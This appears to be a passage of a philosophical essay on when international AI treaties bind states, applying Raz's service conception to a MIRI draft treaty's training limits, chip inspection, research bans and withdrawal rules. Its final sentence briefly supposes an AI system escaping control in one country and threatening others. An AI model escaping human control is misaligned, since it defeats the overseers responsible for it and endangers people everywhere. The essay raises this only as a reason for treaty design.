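Raz's oath suggests that this doesn't settle the moral question, since the army that threatened him was presumably acting within the law. It helps to ask what the supplier was entitled to withhold, and for what purpose. A country that makes advanced chips may refuse to sell 50,000 of them to a government that won't accept limits on what it trains, just as a gun shop may refuse a customer who won't show a licence. A government that ratifies the treaty to get the chips has accepted a reasonable condition, and its promise should bind it.

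But the supplier might also withhold the chips that hospitals need for their scanners until the government ratified a treaty reserving the largest training runs for the supplier's own companies. Those chips have little to do with the danger, and the treaty is partly a way of making money. There is no good reason for a promise obtained this way to bind anyone. The size of the loss also matters, because a country can refuse if it would lose a thousandth of its national income but may have no realistic choice if it would lose a tenth.

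The invalid promise removes only one possible source of duty. A conscript whose oath doesn't bind him should still obey the officer in charge of the rifle range, because people may be walking behind the targets. The government that gave in to the threat over the hospital chips could have a duty to follow the treaty's training limit if the limit passed Raz's test, but it would have no duty to protect the supplier's monopoly. It would have good reason to examine the limit closely, because people who use threats to get a treaty ratified may have written it for their own benefit.

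### Terms written by two powers

The United States and China could write an AI treaty by themselves and offer it to everyone else on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. They might do this without threatening anyone, but Scherz warns that stark inequalities in bargaining power can still prevent consent from being genuine.

Most other governments might do better by accepting the terms than by facing an unrestrained race, but the two powers would be the ones running that race. A factory owner who offers to stop poisoning his neighbour's well in return for the neighbour's fishing rights is trading something he already owes, even if the neighbour would be wise to accept. Likewise, if the two powers already have a duty not to endanger everyone else, they can't fairly demand a permanent veto in return for restraint and then say that the others agreed to it.

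Some unequal terms are defensible. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. The other parties agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment by all parties to negotiate on disarmament. Nearly every country joined. An AI treaty might let two countries keep very large models they had already trained, because nobody could be sure of destroying every copy. But if those two countries did not keep the promises they made in exchange, the others would have less reason to consider themselves bound.

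### Consent by governments that nobody elected

Many of the governments ratifying an AI treaty would not be democratic. Scherz recommends a general presumption that a state's consent expresses its people's political autonomy and is enough to give a treaty authority over that state. She extends this to non-democratic states because their people already have little say at home, and disregarding their states' decisions would "add insult to injury" by denying them international representation too.

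She allows that the presumption sometimes fails. Non-democratic governments might not promote their people's autonomy, and she wants international institutions to avoid reinforcing unjust power within states. If an autocrat ratified a training limit in exchange for foreign software that could identify protesters, it would be hard to call that exchange his people's choice.

In *The Legitimacy of International Law*, van Rooyen (2019) takes the stricter view that state consent can't make international law legitimate unless the individuals in the state have authorised it, arguably through democratic deliberation. On this view, the Chinese government's ratification wouldn't be enough to make an AI treaty legitimate, even though the treaty would be of little use without China.

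Scherz's presumption is better suited to a training limit, because the limit would protect people in China as much as anyone else, and they would gain nothing if foreigners declared their government's promise worthless. The stricter view is more persuasive when a government signs away something that belongs to its citizens, for example by letting a treaty body read every AI engineer's private messages. Van Rooyen also proposes an international harm principle that would better protect third parties from indirect harm. It could apply if two states freely agreed to let each other carry out dangerous training runs, since the people they endangered would not have consented.

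### Leaving on notice

A treaty can have authority over a state that is free to leave it, since people are often under an authority that they can leave. A footballer, for example, can retire whenever he likes, but he can't overrule the referee while he is playing.

The right to leave would destroy the treaty's authority only if a state could use it whenever it wanted to disobey. If withdrawal took effect at once, a government could withdraw and begin a forbidden training run the same day, so the limit would never stop it from acting on its own judgment about the run. A notice period prevents this, although a government could still buy chips and build a data centre while it was a party, give notice when everything was ready, and start training the day its withdrawal took effect.

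Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also restricts the grounds for leaving. A party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and say what the events are. The party judges its own interests, so the clause is easy to abuse, but it excludes some reasons and not others, as Raz thought directives did. A government can honestly invoke it because it fears an invasion, but not because it has found a rich buyer for a bomb.

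North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In March 1993, during a dispute over inspections, it gave notice of withdrawal, but it suspended the withdrawal that June, one day before it was due to take effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, on the grounds that only one day of its notice was left. It complained of American threats and said that it did not intend to make nuclear weapons, but it tested one in October 2006. The other parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid.

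If the duty to comply comes only from a promise, how long North Korea had that duty depends on this argument about dates. Its promise expired on 11 January 2003 if it could use the notice it had given ten years earlier, but lasted until April if it had to give notice again. Its neighbours had as much to fear from a North Korean bomb in either case.

On Raz's account, the treaty's authority depends on whether its rules would still have helped North Korea act on its reasons. The government could argue that nuclear weapons would protect the population from an attack. If the threat was real, that was a reason to have them, even though the people who gave it also wanted to stay in power. But the state also had reasons not to endanger South Korean and Japanese cities or encourage other governments to build their own nuclear weapons. Weighing these reasons is difficult, and is no easier after a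 notice period ends.

### A lawful exit while the danger remains

Suppose a state leaves an AI treaty after giving a full year's notice and then prepares a training run above the limit. The limit is still a good guide to danger, and the remaining parties still follow it. The state has kept its promise, and it no longer has to pay the fee or send a report every March.

The service conception can still give the state a duty to keep to the limit after it leaves the treaty. If following the limit helped the state avoid endangering other people on its last day of membership, following it will normally help the next day too. The state is now in much the same position as a holdout, but it has less excuse for ignoring the limit because it has had years to see whether the treaty body judges well.

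Its departure can also increase the danger. If other states thought it was 90 per cent likely to hold back, and its notice of withdrawal lowers their estimate to 50 per cent, that estimate is now below the 2/3 they need in the trust game, and they have reason to race. The departing state could reduce this effect by publicly promising to keep to the limit anyway and letting inspectors stay.

Scherz thinks a state should revoke its consent only if an institution fails to fulfil its purpose or violates equal autonomy. The state should also consider whether a feasible alternative exists, how the transition would work and what signal its departure would send. A treaty body that began regulating school software, far beyond what its members had accepted, could give a state a good reason to leave, but the prospect of a profitable training run would not. Scherz adds that consent can't serve its purpose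 if states constantly reconsider it.

Fairness might also count against leaving. Suppose a treaty requires one group of states to dismantle their largest data centres in its first five years and a second group to do so in the next five. In the fifth year, a state in the second group gives notice and leaves with its data centres intact. It has broken no promise, but it has benefited from the first group's sacrifice without making its own.

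Raz had two objections to arguments like this. He doubted that people owe anything for benefits they did not request or could not refuse, and he thought an act that harms nobody and does not impede a public good could not be unfair. The first objection has less force here, because the departing state asked for the others' restraint when it ratified. The second could excuse the state if its data centres only forecast the weather, but not if it used them for dangerous training that made the others' sacrifice pointless.

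A state's promise to keep to a limit can still bind it after the limit has lost its authority. If a new training method makes the limit useless as a guide to danger, Raz's test may no longer support following it. But other parties may have planned on the state's compliance until its notice of withdrawal expires, and the state owes them that compliance unless they release it or keeping to the limit would do serious harm.

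After North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, the Security Council ordered it to comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty's obligations, whether or not it had left the treaty. North Korea had separately consented to such orders by joining the United Nations in 1991. If the United States or China lawfully left an AI treaty and resumed dangerous training, the other states could no longer hold it to its promise, and it could veto any Security Council order to comply. The other states' moral case against the training would depend on how dangerous it was and how well the treaty's limit still helped to avoid that danger.

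## The test applied to a draft AI treaty, clause by clause

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft of a treaty to limit AI training, with 15 articles and a commentary on each. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote it. MIRI is a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe.

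No state has adopted the draft. Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for it did not exist, and they call the draft's numbers guesses. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still refers readers to the 2025 text, and the version Scher and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference has the same training thresholds. The talks between the United States and China are much more modest and, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out, include no means of enforcement or verification.

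The drafters defend their treaty by citing the danger of superintelligence and do not appeal to a theory of authority. Readers must therefore infer from its text whether it passes Raz's test.

### Two governors and three subjects

Under Article III, an Executive Council sets policy, and a Coalition Technical Body does the daily work under a Director-General whom the Council appoints. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can act only when both agree. Either can also veto the technical body's decisions.

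The treaty would affect states very differently, so it helps to imagine three. The leader has the best AI companies and a seat on the Council. The doubter is its closest rival, also has a seat, and does not believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The small state has no seat and no company near the frontier, but one of its universities owns 64 of Nvidia's powerful H100 chips, which would cost about $2 million at the 2025 prices in the draft. The draft uses the H100 as its unit of computing capacity.

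Either great power could be the doubter, and the leader could have doubts too. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Donald Trump called superintelligence "almost completely good" in November 2026 but added that it needed watching.

### The limit on training

Article IV bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps developers count to measure computation. It also bans further training of existing models beyond 10²³ operations. New runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval, and smaller ones do not. The parties issue this directive together by adopting the text, and each state must then enforce it on its own companies.

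The limit serves every state's reason not to expose people to a catastrophe. But the leader alone could judge which runs are dangerous at least as well as the limit does. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. One of them, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. If the leader's scientists say that repeating such a run would be safe, they are probably right.

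Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was. At that rate, a training run at the limit two years from now would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations today, more than twice what DeepSeek-R1 took.

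The limit's authority over the leader therefore rests on this safety margin and on coordination. According to the draft, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. A pause that China also kept would achieve much more, so the leader has a good reason to follow the common limit as long as the doubter does too.

Disbelief alone does not release the doubter from the limit. It would be released if large training runs in fact carried no serious danger, because the limit would then deprive it of useful products and give it nothing in return. The small state has hardly anything to lose, and its main duty is to turn away companies that want to move there to escape the limit.

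A state should not decide for itself whether to allow a training run that could endanger everyone. States also give up less under the draft because the technical body may allow larger runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Ratification only adds a promise to the other parties. Whether a state could check that others were keeping to the limit depends on the rules for chips.

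The approval rule for medium-sized runs is much weaker. One inspector representing the United States and one representing China must both be at the site and approve the run in writing. Suppose the small state's university wants to train a model in the national language, using 10²³ operations. Its 64 chips could finish in about 18 days. The American inspector might refuse because the model looked dangerous, or because an American company hoped to sell the university a similar one. The article does not require the inspector to give a reason.

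Raz's dependence thesis requires directives to rest on the subject's own reasons, and the university cannot tell whether a refusal does. The state agreed to this procedure when it ratified the treaty, so it may owe the other parties obedience, but that duty would come from its promise rather than from the procedure's authority. A rule that required written reasons and allowed an appeal would have a far better claim to authority.

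### Counting and inspecting chips

Under Article V, states have 120 days to move every cluster of chips larger than 16 H100s into a declared site. They must update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Owners keep their chips and can still use them for permitted work. Article VII lets the technical body choose how to monitor that work, for example with resident inspectors or tamper-proof cameras. If the body cannot tell what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off.

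These rules serve a state's need for assurance. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. No government can get access to foreign sites on its own authority, so following a common rule is clearly better than each state deciding which of its sites to open. A state might still want to decide for itself whether to open its military sites, and Article VII allows less intrusive checks there.

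The checks would work best on the largest training runs, which matter most. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors and intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about a site with 1,000, and think it could be quite difficult to find one with fewer than 100. On their assumptions about efficiency, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in 12 days, but would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶. A state could therefore be fairly confident that its rival was not hiding an enormous run, but much less confident about a small one.

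The small state would be less well informed than the other two. The technical body must give the United States and China everything it learns, but it has no such duty to other parties. A challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice, needs the consent of both Council members, so each can block an inspection on its own territory. Like Uruguay in the earlier example, the small state would mostly have to trust what those two countries told it unless the inspectors reported to every party.

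The small state should still declare its university's chips. Other countries have good reason to ask where the chips are, and answering is a small burden. The state's ratification matters here because it gives foreign inspectors the permission they legally need to enter its territory.

### The ban on research

The research rules are among the hardest to judge, because the limit on training would not work for long without them. It would take 16 H100s two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. If the computation needed for the same result fell by two-thirds every year, then after four years the same chips could get that result in nine days. A single invention can bring years of this progress at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

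Article VIII restricts research on how to train general-purpose models better, train them across scattered sites, and design or make better AI chips. A division of the technical body decides whether states must monitor or prohibit each kind of research. Nobody may fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, remains unrestricted. Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials may interview researchers, and the technical body may track where they work.

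Suppose a mathematician in the small state discovers a way to train models with a tenth of the usual computation. Her government would be poorly placed to decide whether she should publish it, because the danger depends on what developers everywhere could build with her method, and publication cannot be undone. A specialised body that sees research from many countries would probably judge better.

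The freedom to study and teach is central to a free society, and the independence condition should protect much of it. A mathematician working on a proof at home endangers nobody, but publishing a dangerous training method makes it available to every careless developer in the world. The condition therefore permits a common rule against publishing such methods, but not one that stops a lecturer from explaining old methods to students. Whether Article VIII would prohibit such teaching depends on how the technical body defines prohibited research.

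Compliance with the ban is also hard to check. A few people with ordinary computers might invent a new approach to AI, and the drafters concede that intelligence agencies could miss a small group. The implications depend on whether a state would publish its research or keep it secret.

A leading state that distrusts its rival has strong reason not to publish its research, since the rival could use the results. The ban on publication can therefore bind the leading state even if the rival may be cheating. The leading state has less reason to stop secret research, because it may need that research to avoid falling behind a secret programme run by its rival. This is a problem for the treaty, because secret work in the best laboratories may be the most dangerous kind.

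Good chip inspection would reduce what a government loses by stopping the research, because the government could not do much with a new training method while foreign inspectors were watching all of its large data centres. This argument fails only if the method is so efficient that a small hidden site is enough. In that case the research ban is most needed and hardest to check, and its authority over the two great powers would depend on whether interviews and whistleblowers could reveal what chip inspectors could not.

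The ban could also obstruct safety work, since a method that makes a model follow instructions better may also make it more capable. Every party sends a representative to the division that decides which research is banned, so the small state has some say. But the state's ratification does not replace the consent of the people affected. For example, a researcher who left the field ten years ago might reasonably object if foreign officials kept a record of every job she took.

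### Who may change the limits

The other hard case is the power to change the treaty's numbers. If methods improved at the estimated rate, the training limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 10²³ operations in two years to keep the most capable permitted models at the same level. A hundred parliaments could not ratify changes that quickly. Article III therefore lets the technical body propose changes, and the Director-General can make urgent changes immediately. An urgent change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

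This gives the technical body very little authority over the leader or the doubter. After the 30 days, each is bound only by changes it has accepted, like neighbours who have exchanged promises. They may not be bound even during the 30 days, because the article also gives each Council member a general veto over the technical body's decisions and does not make clear whether a member could use it on the first day. If a member could, neither power would ever be under anyone's direction on this matter.

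The veto also favours the doubter. When methods improve, a fixed limit allows more capable models every year, so the doubter can loosen the treaty in practice by refusing to change the limit. The leader cannot tighten the common limit by itself, though it could hold its own companies to a lower one.

The small state is in a very different position. Under Article XIV, the Council can amend the whole treaty, and an amendment binds every party as soon as the United States and China agree on it. The other parties may attend a review conference every three years and make recommendations, which the Council can ignore. The Montreal Protocol gives outvoted states much more protection because it requires two separate majorities.

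When the two powers lower the limit, the small state still has good reason to follow them. They are better informed than its ministries. They are also rivals that would profit from larger training runs, so their agreement to forbid them is good evidence that the danger is real.

The two powers might instead raise the limit, allowing themselves runs of 10²⁶ operations because both hoped to profit. This would give the small state no directive to obey or disobey, but its people would bear part of the risk. The small state could follow every rule in the treaty and still insist that the two powers have a duty not to endanger its people, whatever limit they have chosen.

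An amendment could also have little to do with safety, for example by requiring every party to buy monitoring equipment from American or Chinese companies. The small state's original consent should not cover such a rule, which would not help it act on its reasons. The treaty could avoid much of the problem by letting the Council tighten limits on its own but requiring approval from a majority of the other parties to loosen them or add new subjects.

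The drafters might reply that the two powers would never accept this, and that the treaty is useless without them. Scher and colleagues argue that having few decision-makers makes the treaty more flexible, and that its structure reflects where power lies. They may be right about what is politically possible, but a small state that accepts an unequal structure to get a treaty at all does not thereby have a duty to accept whatever the Council does under it.

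### Chips and force outside the treaty

Article VI creates a presumption against selling AI chips to states outside the treaty. It directs the members that make chips, not the states that want to buy them. These members have reason to follow it, since an unmonitored buyer could undo everyone else's restraint. They can also check most sales, because only a few companies can make advanced chips. The rule is easier to defend if any state can get chips by joining. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that China objected to "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI. The same complaint would be fair against a treaty that turned away willing states.

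Article XII goes much further. Any party with "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build a superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits may sabotage the project, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. The action should be a last resort and must be necessary and proportionate. But under Article II, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is assumed to be trying to build a superintelligence. A state outside the treaty could therefore risk an attack by carrying out a training run half the size of DeepSeek-R1's.

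Such coercion does not depend on authority over the target. The directive in Article XII that does raise a question of authority forbids the other members from treating a measured attack as a provocation or taking reprisals.

Suppose the leader bombs a data centre in a country allied with the small state. The small state has to stand aside on the leader's word that the evidence was credible. The Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards, but the leader can block a finding against itself. The small state would be deferring to the attacker, which has the strongest motive to believe it was right, rather than to a less biased judge.

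Scher and colleagues defend the article by saying that deterrence works better when states know what to expect, and that written conditions may prevent abuse. They also point out that no agreement could stop a state from protecting itself. These reasons suggest that the article might be useful, but it would have a better claim to authority over the other members if the technical body had to confirm the evidence first, except when there was no time.

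Ratification makes some difference, because a member has promised not to retaliate. That promise might hold if the evidence was overwhelming and the attack destroyed only an empty data centre, but it would be unlikely to hold if the attacker had invented the evidence.

### Leaving the treaty

Article XV lets a state withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with three under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year it must hand over or disable all its chip clusters above 16 H100s, along with its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it can still face action under Article XII.

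The long notice period serves all three states, because each needs time to respond if another leaves. Giving up the chips also stops a departing state from using that time to prepare a forbidden run. Other states could check most of this, since the register would already list the chips.

But the rule covers far more than dangerous equipment. If the small state withdrew, its university would lose its 64 chips even if it used them only to forecast floods. Continued inspection would protect other countries almost as well, so the small state would have little reason of its own to give up the chips. It would have a duty to do so mainly because it promised to, and perhaps because other members had sold it the chips on that understanding.

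The leader would have to dismantle most of its AI industry, and nobody could easily make it comply. The other states should not rely much on this part of the treaty, whatever the leader has promised.

### Verdicts for the three states

"Yes" in the table means the provision would probably have authority over the state under Raz's test, apart from any duty created by a promise. The doubter's verdicts all assume that the danger is real.

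| Provision | Leader | Doubter | Small state | Disputed fact that could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on runs above 10²⁴ operations | Yes, if the doubter complies | Yes, if the leader complies | Yes | Whether large runs risk a catastrophe |
| Approval of medium-sized runs | Weak | Weak | No, unless inspectors must give reasons | Whether runs of this size are harmless |
| Registration and inspection of chips | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it receives the results | Whether small hidden sites could be dangerous |
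| Ban on publishing training methods | Yes | Yes | Yes | How fast methods would otherwise improve |
| Ban on secret research | Only if it can check the doubter | Only if it can check the leader | Yes | Whether anyone can detect secret research |
| Power to change limits | Almost none | Almost none | Yes, for stricter limits | Whether the technical body judges danger well |
| Ban on chip sales to outsiders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Whether outsiders could build dangerous models |
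| Duty not to retaliate after an attack | No | No | No | None |
| Notice before withdrawal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Whether the danger would still exist |
| Surrender of chips on withdrawal | For the largest sites | For the largest sites | No | Whether inspection would be enough |

The small state has the clearest reasons to obey most of the treaty and the least say in it. The leader's duties depend heavily on what the doubter does, and the doubter's depend on whether AI poses a serious danger, which the two disagree about. If the doubter is right that it doesn't, almost every "yes" in the table becomes a "no", for the leader as well.

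The conclusion that some clauses fail the test is more secure than the conclusion that others pass. Even someone convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone should object to refusals without reasons and to a duty to accept an attacker's word.

Another disputed fact is how much existing models could contribute to building a superintelligence. The draft leaves people largely free to run these models. Scher and colleagues thought this acceptable because, as of August 2025, the models did not obviously seem able to contribute much. Governments considering the treaty now would have to check this again. If existing models can do much of the research themselves, a limit on training does not address part of the danger, and states that followed it could be much less safe than they believed.

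### A convention about rights

Doubts about superintelligence make hardly any difference to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention. The encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* describes its purpose as keeping activities involving AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention requires remedies for people whose rights have been violated, and someone who loses a disability benefit because of faulty software has a complaint whether or not anybody ever builds a superintelligence. It also contains general principles, such as equality and privacy, and requires states to manage the risks that AI systems pose to human rights.

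The parties again issue the directives jointly, and Portfolio notes that the Conference of the Parties would not be a court and could not impose sanctions. The reasons the convention serves are mainly a government's duties to its own people. All three states have those duties, and the small state may have as much to do as the leader, since its welfare office can buy the same faulty software.

Whether a state would do better by following the convention depends more on its courts than on its technical expertise. A country with independent judges and a strict privacy regulator might gain very little, while one whose police secretly use AI to rank suspects could gain a great deal, even if it had the best AI companies.

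Other states' behaviour also matters less. A government has no reason to let its police use unreliable face recognition just because a neighbouring country does. The convention could therefore keep its authority over a state after several others had broken it, whereas a training limit might not. The people affected could often complain to a court or a newspaper at home, so nobody would need satellites to see whether the convention was helping.

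The independence condition is harder to satisfy. Countries can reasonably disagree about how much a court should explain when it uses software, or how a school should balance privacy against safety. The convention therefore states broad duties and leaves much of the method to each state. This protects self-government, but it also replaces less of a government's own judgement. A ministry with a duty to be transparent must still decide which documents to publish, whereas a company under a limit of 10²⁴ operations knows exactly where to stop.

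Consent also matters more here. A state outside the convention has the same basic duty not to discriminate against its citizens, but it has no duty to report to the Conference of the Parties, and its refusal to join does not endanger people abroad in the way a reckless training run could. The preamble to the Council of Europe (2024) text welcomes co-operation with "other States that share the same values", which is a sensible way to choose partners for a treaty about rights. A treaty to prevent a catastrophe also has to include powerful states that do not share those values, because an AI system that escaped control in one of them would threaten everyone else.
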